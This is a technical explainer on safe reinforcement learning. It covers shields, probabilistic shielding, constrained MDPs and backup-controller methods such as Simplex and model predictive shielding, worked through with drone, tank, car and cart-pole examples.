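# Shields and backup controllers for safe reinforcement learning without an accurate environment model

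## Background: learning by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing the results. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the current state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to maximize the total reward. Because nobody has to show the agent the right action, the method is attractive for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, where engineers can often score good behaviour more easily than they can write it down. However, the agent mostly finds out that an action is bad by taking it.

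Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is harmless in a board game but dangerous for a drone that could fly into a building. Safe reinforcement learning deals with cases where some errors are unacceptable. Two of its devices act just before an action takes effect. A shield, which control engineers call a "safety filter", blocks or replaces actions that look too dangerous. A backup controller is a simple, trusted policy that can take over and bring the system back to safety. Both depend on predicting what an action would lead to. Designers can compute that prediction if they have an accurate model of the environment, but otherwise the remaining protection depends on what they do know.

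### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The city is a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The state is the drone's current cell, and the actions are north, east, south and west. In the experiments, the agent earns a reward for reaching the delivery point and loses reward for a collision and, in a smaller amount, for every step. A southwest wind makes the outcome of a move uncertain. If the drone heads north from Cell 4A, it reaches Cell 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into Cell 5B, which contains a building.

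The standard formal model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to contain everything that affects what happens next. Position is enough for the grid drone, but the state of a real vehicle must also include speed and heading.

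At the start, the agent doesn't know which actions lead to high reward, so it has to try unfamiliar ones (exploration) while also using those it has found to be good (exploitation). A common method is to take a random action on, say, 10% of steps and the action that looks best on the rest. This method treats a random action that would wreck the drone the same as one that would only waste a second.

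### Failure states, and states that are already lost

Safety here means staying out of a set of failure states, such as all states in which a drone is inside a building. This set is usually easy to specify, but staying out of it is difficult because an agent that is still outside the set may already be unable to avoid entering it.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs v²/(2a), or about 56 metres, to stop. If there is a wall 40 metres ahead and no room to swerve, the car has not yet hit anything, but it will hit the wall at about 16 metres per second even if it brakes immediately. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls a state collision-free if the robot touches nothing now, and safe only if some way of steering and braking keeps it collision-free from then on. States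 that are collision-free but not safe are "inevitable collision states", or, less formally, doomed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a wingman that is still just over 30 metres from the lead aircraft but is flying too fast to turn, climb or descend in time to avoid it.

Because of doomed states, a shield must do more than forbid steps that lead directly into a failure state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller that follows only this rule may eventually reach a state where every action breaks it. The driver of the car above could have accelerated towards the wall for quite a while without breaking the rule. To stay safe, the agent must remain inside the viability kernel, the set of all states from which it can avoid failure forever. This is the largest safe set, and finding it requires knowing how the system moves, not just where the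 obstacles are.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, consider a model car on a track inside a space of 6 by 4 metres. The car may travel at between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and can change speed by at most 1 metre per second squared. Slowing from the top speed to the lowest takes 1.12 metres, more than a quarter of the short side, and because the car can't stop, it has to steer out of danger. A position that is safe at one speed can therefore make failure unavoidable at another.

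When outcomes depend on chance, it is less clear which states to count as dangerous. From Cell 4A, the drone may end up in a building whether the agent chooses north or east, but it may also avoid one. Koenighofer and colleagues take the worst case and class a state as dangerous if the environment could force a failure whatever the agent does. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a state viable if some policy has a probability of at least 1 − δ of avoiding failure for the next T steps, where δ is a small number. The papers also use the word "safe" differently. Eisele and colleagues use it to mean only that a state is not itself a failure, so they can write that "some safe states inevitably lead to failure", which would be a contradiction in Derajić's terms.

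### Safe when finished, or safe while learning

People often confuse whether a learning agent's final policy avoids failures with how many failures the agent had while learning it.

A textbook exercise shows that an agent can learn a safe policy and still fail repeatedly while learning it. The agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, and a fall earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. An agent that uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and takes a random action on 10% of steps learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge. That policy is safe, since the grid has no wind and the policy never steps over the edge. But the agent keeps falling for as long as it explores. A random action picks one of four directions, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a random move off the cliff, and over ten such steps the chance of a fall is more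 than one in five.

Koenighofer and colleagues measured something similar with two drones, modelling the second as trying to collide with the first. The agent without a shield learned to keep clear and finished with about the same reward as the shielded agent, so a test of the two finished policies might have shown little difference. During training, however, the unshielded agent repeatedly committed violations, while the shielded agent committed none.

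Eisele and colleagues use "training-time safety" to mean avoiding failures during learning. It is the harder requirement, because the agent knows least when it most needs to try things. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction is exploratory to some degree and any of them might end in catastrophe. Training-time safety matters when the agent learns, or goes on learning, on real equipment. If all the learning happens in a simulator, crashes do no damage and only the finished policy needs to be safe.

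Published results do not always make clear whether they measure safety during learning or after it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, added a shield to driving policies in four simulated traffic tasks and cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. That is a large improvement, but the policies had already finished learning, so neither rate includes the crashes they had while learning.

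The phrase "after the fact" is ambiguous in the same way. It can refer to a moment within a single step, when the shield replaces the agent's proposed action before that action takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this arrangement for learning agents as "post-posed" shielding, alongside "preemptive" shielding, in which the agent chooses only from a list of safe actions. Both operate from the first step of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still makes this distinction between pre-shields and post-shields. It notes that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask over its actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but may bias what the agent learns.

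In the other sense, "after" means after training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) apply their pre-shield during learning and add their post-shield only once learning is over, so the post-shield does not protect the agent while it learns. They found that pre-shielding worked better, but their comparison changes both the position of the shield and when it starts working, so it is not evidence that overwriting actions during training is worse than masking them.

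### Penalties and cost limits

Penalizing failures through the reward is a more obvious idea than using a shield, and practitioners routinely do it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if it has misjudged the value of states it has rarely seen.

In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, a player has to keep a ball bouncing for 120 seconds by hitting it from time to time. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, and letting the ball stop carries a penalty of 1,000. Their software learned a near-optimal strategy that uses about 48 hits, but it is unsafe because the ball can still stop. Skipping a hit avoids a penalty of 1, so it lowers the expected total whenever it raises the chance of the ball stopping by less than one in a thousand. A larger penalty for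 letting the ball stop lowers this threshold but does not remove it.

A more careful approach keeps the two quantities apart. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal to the MDP, a cost c that is never negative and that marks unsafe events. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁] ≤ B,

where T is the length of an episode (one run of the task) and B is a budget. Nobody has to decide any more how many deliveries a crash is worth. But the limit applies to an average.

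Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. With a budget of 0.01, an agent that uses its full budget crashes about a hundred times over 10,000 episodes and still satisfies the constraint. If costs can accumulate within an episode, a low average can also include an episode with many violations. For example, fifty violations in one episode and none in the next 99 average half a violation per episode. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a plant with a maximum temperature, where the constraint keeps the expected cost of overheating below a threshold over many episodes but does not prohibit any single case of it.

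Setting B to zero would require failures to have probability zero, since costs are never negative. But if a gust can always push the drone into a wall, no policy meets this constraint. The constraint also applies only to the solution, and the agent starts from some other policy. Without a model, the agent has to estimate the expected cost by counting failures, and even a thousand episodes without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of around 0.3%.

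### How much of a model?

An environment model is a description of which states can follow each action in each state, and with what probability. In an MDP that is P(s′ | s, a). Plenty of reinforcement learning does without one. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and after every step corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

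Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state just reached, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The update does not use P, so the agent needs only what it has just observed by acting.

A shield cannot rely on trial and error, because it has to identify dangerous actions before the agent takes them. So an agent can learn its task without a model and still need one for its shield. In the drone experiments above, the agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses no model, while a separate program computed the shield from a full description of the grid. "Model-free" in a paper's title may therefore describe only the learner. However, the shield's model can be much smaller than a model for the task would need to be. Koenighofer and colleagues leave out whatever is irrelevant to collisions, such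 as the temperature or the delivery address.

Brorholt and colleagues state that shielding needs a model to guarantee safety during learning, and that model-free alternatives make exploration safer but offer no guarantees. How far this holds depends on what counts as having a model, which is a matter of degree.

With exact probabilities, designers can calculate the chance that a given move leads to a crash within, say, the next 20 steps. For a machine without randomness, the equivalent of these probabilities is a set of equations of motion, like those Wang and colleagues give for their car.

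Sometimes designers have only the transition graph, which shows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. They know that a drone heading north from Cell 4A may reach 4B or 5B, but not how often it reaches each. Koenighofer and colleagues note that there may be too little data to derive probabilities, and in that case they treat the wind as an opponent. This can still support an absolute guarantee, but a once-in-a-century gust then counts as much as a daily one.

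A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. Crashes in a simulator are harmless, but the program may contain a lot of knowledge in a form that nobody can analyse. Brorholt and colleagues could not calculate the transitions exactly, so they divided the states of their systems into small regions, ran the simulator from selected points in each region and recorded where it ended up. Sampling can miss a transition, so they claim strong statistical safety rather than a hard guarantee.

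Logged data are more limited because designers cannot use them to try actions that were not recorded. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the data are a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier policy produced. If that policy never flew close to a building, the logs do not show what happens there. Logs from a careful pilot are especially limited because they contain hardly any failures to learn from.

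An agent with the least prior knowledge has only a signal that a failure has happened, such as one from a bumper switch, so it has no evidence about what causes failures until it has had one. Eisele and colleagues assume slightly more. They give their algorithm the set of failure states and some initial data from the environment. The algorithm learns a model from these and trains a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the model's predictions are still uncertain.

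## Shields computed from a known model

Designers who have a model of the environment can compute a shield before the agent starts acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the standard construction for learning agents. The construction uses reactive synthesis, which automatically derives controllers from the rules they must satisfy. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank.

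The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so an agent has to learn when to open and close the valve. The agent must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and after each switch it must leave the valve in its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

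### From rules to permitted actions

Designers first translate the rules into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the observation and the action at every time step. Its state records whatever the rules depend on, which here includes how long ago the valve last switched. Breaking a rule sends the automaton to an error state. This turns a rule about sequences of actions into a rule about single states, which is that the automaton must never enter the error state.

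A second automaton, the abstraction, describes the tank. It specifies which water levels can follow each level when the valve is open or closed, but omits probabilities and energy use. The abstraction has to cover everything the real tank can do. It may also include behavior that never occurs in the real tank, which lets designers simplify it. A finite abstraction can therefore be enough even for an environment with infinitely many states.

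The next step combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. A state of the game is a pair (q, m), where q is the state of the safety automaton and m the state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks an observation l, such as the water level, the agent picks an action a, and both automata move:

(q, m) → (δ_rules(q, l, a), δ_tank(m, l, a))

The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. The environment may pick any observation that fits the abstraction, however unlikely. If it picks one that does not fit, the agent wins immediately, because the shield only has to work for tanks that match the abstraction. The game for this tank has 602 states.

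Solving the game means finding its winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure indefinitely. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a computation that works backwards from failure. It marks the failure states, then marks every state from which the environment can force a move to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

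The shield then permits exactly those actions that lead to a winning state. If g is the current state of the game and W the winning region,

permitted(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

For the tank, this shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The rules don't state this limit, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

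### The shield in the learning loop

At each step of learning, a pre-shield looks up the permitted actions and passes the list to the agent. A post-shield uses the same list to check the action that the agent proposes. Either way, the shield updates its own state after the action. With a post-shield, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that it permits. The choice of how to score a rejected proposal affects learning but not safety.

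In general, the agent needs to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For example, whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open, which the agent cannot infer from the water level.

The designers must know the rules the shield will enforce, an abstraction that covers all possible behaviour of the environment, and enough about the current situation to match it to a state in that abstraction. They don't need to know the reward or any probabilities. In one experiment, an agent played the Atari submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen. The rules concerned only when to surface, so the shield used just the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board.

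In return, if the game starts in a winning state, no sequence of proposals from the agent can break a rule. This holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, and the shield always leaves at least one action open. The construction also guarantees minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking it would create a risk of breaking a rule whatever the agent did afterwards. A more permissive shield would therefore need a more precise abstraction.

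Both guarantees depend on the abstraction being right. If the inlet could in fact deliver 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

In these small examples, computing the shield took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a simulated car that had to avoid walls. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it, the car was still crashing at the end of training.

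### Permitting some risk

An absolute shield like this one permits only actions that carry no risk, so it blocks every action if a gust can always push the drone into a building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses transition probabilities to compare each action with the safest one available. Its shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the risk of the safest action. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above zero.

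Other shields use a fixed threshold. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with three parameters: a horizon of h steps, an acceptable risk θ, and a tolerance κ for states in which no action is safe enough. Let Safe_h(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding failure for h steps from state s. It is 0 if s is a failure state. Otherwise Safe₀(s) = 1, and for longer horizons

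Safe_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Safe_h₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′,

Safe_h(s) = max Safe_h(s, a), over the actions a.

Here Safe_h(s, a) is the chance of staying safe if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible from then on. A computer can work through these equations one horizon at a time, starting from h = 0. The shield permits action a in state s if

Safe_h(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

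If no action qualifies, it permits every action for which

Safe_h(s, a) ≥ max Safe_h(s, a′) − κ, with the maximum over all actions a′.

Suppose θ is 0.05, κ is 0.01, and the three available actions have safety probabilities of 0.80, 0.795 and 0.60. None reaches 0.95, so the shield falls back on the second rule and permits the first two. The agent can still act, but with a risk of about 20%, four times the nominal limit.

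Koenighofer and colleagues tested thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on a delivery drone, with a horizon of 20 steps and a 5% chance that the wind would displace it. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With the other two, it flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training, but the drone earned higher rewards with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

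The horizon matters as much as the threshold. If every step carries some unavoidable risk, however small, failure becomes almost certain over an unlimited time, and no action would meet the threshold. But a short horizon can miss danger further ahead. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. One was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but risked a slip into a failure state. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and its final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100, it took the safe road and never failed. The shield estimated the probabilities from data, but the runs differed only in the horizon.

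Looking further ahead can also make a shield more conservative. In another of their tasks, which rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the failure rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

### How permitted risks add up

Suppose an agent is walking along a cliff edge. Each step along the edge carries a 0.1 chance of a fall, but the agent can always step inland, where it is out of danger. The shield uses θ = 0.1. If the agent takes one more step along the edge, the safest continuation is to turn inland straight afterwards, so

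Safe_h(edge, walk on) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 = 1 − θ,

and the shield permits the step. If the agent survives, it is in the same situation as before, and the shield permits the next step too. The chance of surviving ten such steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The agent falls in about 65% of attempts even though every action met the 10% limit. A longer horizon would not help, because the calculation always supposes that the agent is about to turn inland.

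Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that an agent using such a shield could still violate the safety requirement with high probability through a sequence of bad choices. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) disregards past risk to keep the computation tractable, so its limit applies only from the current state onward. Koenighofer and colleagues give another reason for disregarding past risk, arguing that a shield that remembers it penalizes the agent for dangers it has already survived. That is reasonable for deciding what to do now, but an operator who wants at most one flight in ten to end in a crash needs a limit on the risk over the whole flight.

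Lowering θ can limit the total risk, but it can also make the shield too strict. With θ = 0.01, the total risk over ten steps stays below 10% as long as some action always qualifies. However, this shield would forbid even a single step along the edge, which a 10% limit on total risk would allow.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. The proof amounts to a case in which a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the overall chance of failure may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it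 in both always fails. On any one run, the shield sees what the agent does in one room but not what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, it lets through the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

One partial solution is the "optimistic" shield of Heck and colleagues, which keeps a running total of how much riskier each choice was than the safest one, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. On the cliff, the first step adds 0.1 and the second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, bringing the total to 0.19, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 permits one step and then sends the agent inland. In the two rooms, the total is only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room, so this shield permits both fatal actions. A "pessimistic" version assumes that the agent takes the worst actions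 wherever the shield has no information. This version enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than an absolute shield.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent commit itself in advance. They extend each state with a number q, the chance of failure that the agent may still incur. Along with its action, the agent chooses a value q′ for each possible next state. These values must satisfy

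Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q,

and none may be lower than the smallest failure probability achievable from that state. On the cliff, the agent starts with q = 0.1. A fall counts as 1, so 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1 leaves q′ = 0, and the agent gets one step along the edge. In the example with two rooms, it has to divide its allowance before the coin lands.

If the designers know the safety-relevant dynamics, this method strictly limits the probability of failure over a whole episode, both during and after training. The limit applies to each episode separately, so failures can still add up over a long training run.

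Heck and colleagues also built shields that become more permissive with use. These shields initially permit only the safest actions. After each episode, they add a choice the agent proposed if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit keeps the probability of failure within a set limit. In a drone task with a limit of 20%, an unshielded agent failed 24% of the time, and a memoryless shield with a threshold had no effect. An absolute shield eliminated the failures but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. The growing shield permitted 54% and kept the failure rate at 16%. It requires more computation, and all of these shields assume that the MDP is fully known.

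### Today's tools and the number of states

Writing the model has been a practical obstacle because it usually means describing the environment by hand in a specialist language. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents two tools from June 2026 that reduce this work. MiniGridSafe is a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries, and a single command turns a world's definition into a formal model. TempestPy, a Python library, then calculates the risk of every action in every state and connects the resulting shield to standard learning software. For other environments, users still have to write the model and a function that matches the agent's observations to the model's states.

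One of the test worlds has slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls small, and the agents soon earned high rewards. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second world, an adversary patrols the grid. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably. The software generated each model from the same definition that ran the simulation, so the model and environment could not differ. The results therefore provide little evidence about shields whose models contain mistakes.

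TempestPy stores every state individually, which restricts it to small environments. Each moving object multiplies the number of states. On a grid of 100 cells, one robot has 100 possible positions, but a robot and four other vehicles have 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of positions.

Shields are much easier to compute when the model leaves out whatever is irrelevant to safety. Jansen and colleagues computed shields for Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, but dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Dropping them reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². That was still too many to handle at once, so they looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter.

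Even then, the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the agent. It won no games with or without a shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340.

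Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Continuous quantities increase the number of states especially quickly, because designers have to divide each one into intervals. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are six numbers, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10¹² states, even without modeling wind or other aircraft.

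## Backup controllers and the test of recoverability

The shields described so far classify every state of a model in advance, which becomes impractical when the model has many states. A shield with a trusted backup controller can instead check one action at a time. Before an action is executed, the shield checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could, the action is safe to take, and there is no need to determine which other actions are also safe.

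### A trusted controller beside an untrusted one

The idea comes from industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets factories and defence systems install new control software without shutting down. The usual protection against faults is to run a program on several computers and follow the majority. This does not help with upgrades, because new software has no effect if it runs on a minority of the computers, and if it runs on the majority, a bug in it brings the system down.

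Simplex keeps a simple, trusted controller beside the complex new one. The complex controller can reach the rest of the system only through the trusted one, which takes over when necessary. The trusted controller can also have priority on the processor, so it still gets the computing time it needs if another program is faulty. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into its control software. Their changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

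Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one if they check that its output is sorted and run the slow one whenever it isn't. In a control system, where there may be no way to check whether a command is correct, it is enough to check that a simple backup controller could still stabilize the system after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has its own sophisticated controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle while the first is in use.

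Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, write this rule for a learned policy π̂ as follows, where f(x, u) is the state that follows action u in state x:

use π̂(x) if f(x, π̂(x)) ∈ X_inv, otherwise use π_backup(x).

X_inv is an invariant set of the backup controller: the system never leaves it while that controller is running. The next state is also in X_inv whichever controller acts. Finding a suitable set is difficult because, for most nonlinear systems, a large one takes too much computation and a small one severely limits where the agent can go.

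### Simulating the way back

Model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced, needs only a small invariant set. The agent may leave the set as long as the backup controller can bring it back. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting from there, reaches the invariant set within N steps without a failure on the way. At each time step, the shield does the following:

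1. It computes the state that would follow the learned policy's action.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the invariant set without a failure, it executes the learned policy's action.
4. Otherwise, it discards that action and executes the backup controller's action in the current state.

A vehicle is driving straight at a wall, and its backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². The invariant set consists of all states in which the vehicle has stopped short of the wall with its brakes on. From 8 m/s, the vehicle needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. If the learned policy's action would leave the vehicle 9 metres from the wall at this speed, the simulated vehicle stops with a metre to spare, and the test accepts the action. If the action would leave it 7 metres away at the same speed, the simulated vehicle hits the wall at about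 2.8 m/s, and the test rejects it.

Suppose the vehicle is 9 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, each time step lasts a quarter of a second, and the learned policy proposes holding that speed. The vehicle would then be 7 metres from the wall but need 8 metres to stop, so the shield brakes instead. After one step of braking, the speed is 7 m/s and the wall is 7.125 metres away. Stopping now takes 6.125 metres, so the margin is still one metre. The shield then tests the learned policy's next action. It returns control as soon as the policy proposes an action that passes, even if the vehicle is still moving.

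The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield executes the learned policy's action, that action has passed the test, so the next state is recoverable. If it executes the backup controller's action, the system takes the first step along a path that leads safely to the invariant set. The rest of that path starts from the next state, so the next state is recoverable too. If the system is already in the invariant set, the backup controller keeps it there. Every recoverable state is therefore followed by another, and no recoverable state is a failure. Bastani assumes the system starts in the invariant set, which makes the first state recoverable.

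The simulation covers only N steps, but the guarantee has no time limit, because the backup controller can keep the system in the invariant set forever. The guarantee holds for any learned policy, even one that chooses actions at random, but the proof assumes that the dynamics f are deterministic and known exactly.

Bastani assumes that sensors report obstacle positions accurately, so the same shield can work in a street that nobody has modelled in advance. Bastani and colleagues also tested a simulated bicycle with only a partial view of a hallway. The shield required that the bicycle always be able to stop within the visible part.

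Each decision requires simulating at most N steps of the backup controller, however many states the system has. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can reject the action without losing the guarantee. Proving a policy safe in advance can be far slower. For a cart balancing a pole, Bastani and colleagues needed about 24 minutes to verify a policy over 25 time steps, and the running time grew about a hundredfold between 10 and 20 steps.

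### What goes into a backup controller

Bastani builds the backup controller from a recovery policy, which tries to bring the system to rest in a safe place, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a car, the recovery policy applies the brakes and the equilibrium policy keeps them on.

An upright pole is harder to keep at rest, because the slightest disturbance tips it over. Bastani therefore uses a standard linear controller that pushes back in proportion to the error. To find an invariant set for it, take a function V that grows as the pole moves away from balance, and look for a number ε such that

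V(f(x, π_eq(x))) ≤ V(x) whenever V(x) ≤ ε.

Here π_eq is the linear controller. Since V never increases, a system that starts in the region where V(x) ≤ ε stays there, and the region is a safe invariant set if it contains no failure states. An optimization program can search for a large ε when the equations of motion are polynomials. The equations for the cart and pole are not polynomials, so Bastani used a polynomial approximation. The approximation is very accurate, but the proof no longer strictly applies.

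The recovery policy doesn't need to be proven correct, because the shield simulates every recovery before relying on it. The policy can even be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. If the network recovers poorly, fewer actions pass the test, but those that do are still safe.

In Bastani's experiment, the cart had to move to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. The learned policy had trained in simulation on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, it was always safe without the shield and earned more reward than with it. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one remained safe throughout. The experiment tested the policy only after training, so it did not measure safety during learning.

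### Random disturbances

If wind or friction varies at random, a single successful simulation does not show that the real recovery will succeed. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) assumes that designers know the system's normal dynamics and the probability distribution of the disturbances added to them. The shield simulates many recoveries and draws a box around all the states reached at each time step. These boxes form a tube around the planned path. The shield allows an action if the tube contains no failure states and its last box lies inside the invariant set.

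Li and Bastani tested this on a cart with a pole and on two kinds of moving particle among obstacles. Policies with the robust shield were always safe in these tests, whereas a shield that ignored the disturbances was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. Computing the boxes at every step was too slow, so they computed them once from a fixed starting state and reused them. They also estimated the invariant set from simulations. Both shortcuts weaken the safety guarantee.

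The statistical version of Bastani and colleagues leaves out the boxes. It also assumes known normal dynamics, along with random disturbances that have a known distribution and a maximum size. The shield simulates the proposed action followed by a recovery K times, with fresh disturbances each time, and accepts the action only if all K recoveries succeed. If the true chance of a failed recovery were ε or more, the chance of seeing K successes would be at most (1 − ε)^K. The designers therefore choose K so that

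(1 − ε)^K ≤ δ,

where δ is the acceptable chance that the test wrongly accepts an action. With both ε and δ at 0.05, 59 simulations are enough.

This limits only the risk of a single step, and these risks add up over a run, as they do with probabilistic shields. Bastani and colleagues prove a limit for an entire run of any length by shrinking ε and δ at every step so that their sums stay below chosen totals. But the number of simulations needed then grows quickly. With totals of 0.05, the hundredth step alone would require about 4.2 million. The researchers expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant and accept the weaker guarantee. In their experiments with constant values, no shielded run failed.

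This method took 0.39 seconds to choose an action for the cart, compared with an estimated 57 seconds for the robust version at the same nominal level of safety. With ε and δ at 0.01, the times were 3 seconds and more than half an hour. Even 0.39 seconds is slow for a machine that has to correct its balance many times a second.

Randomness can also represent the designers' uncertainty about the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses it this way to test recoverability with a model learned from data.

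### Why a weak backup controller makes the agent timid

The shield permits an action only if the backup controller can recover from the result. Suppose the vehicle in front of the wall has the same brakes, but its backup controller uses only half their power, slowing it at 2 m/s². It now needs 16 metres to stop from 8 m/s, so the test rejects this speed at 9, 12 or 15 metres, although full braking would be enough. At 9 metres, the highest permitted speed falls from about 8.5 m/s to 6 m/s. This limit applies even if the learned policy can brake harder, because the test uses only the backup controller's braking.

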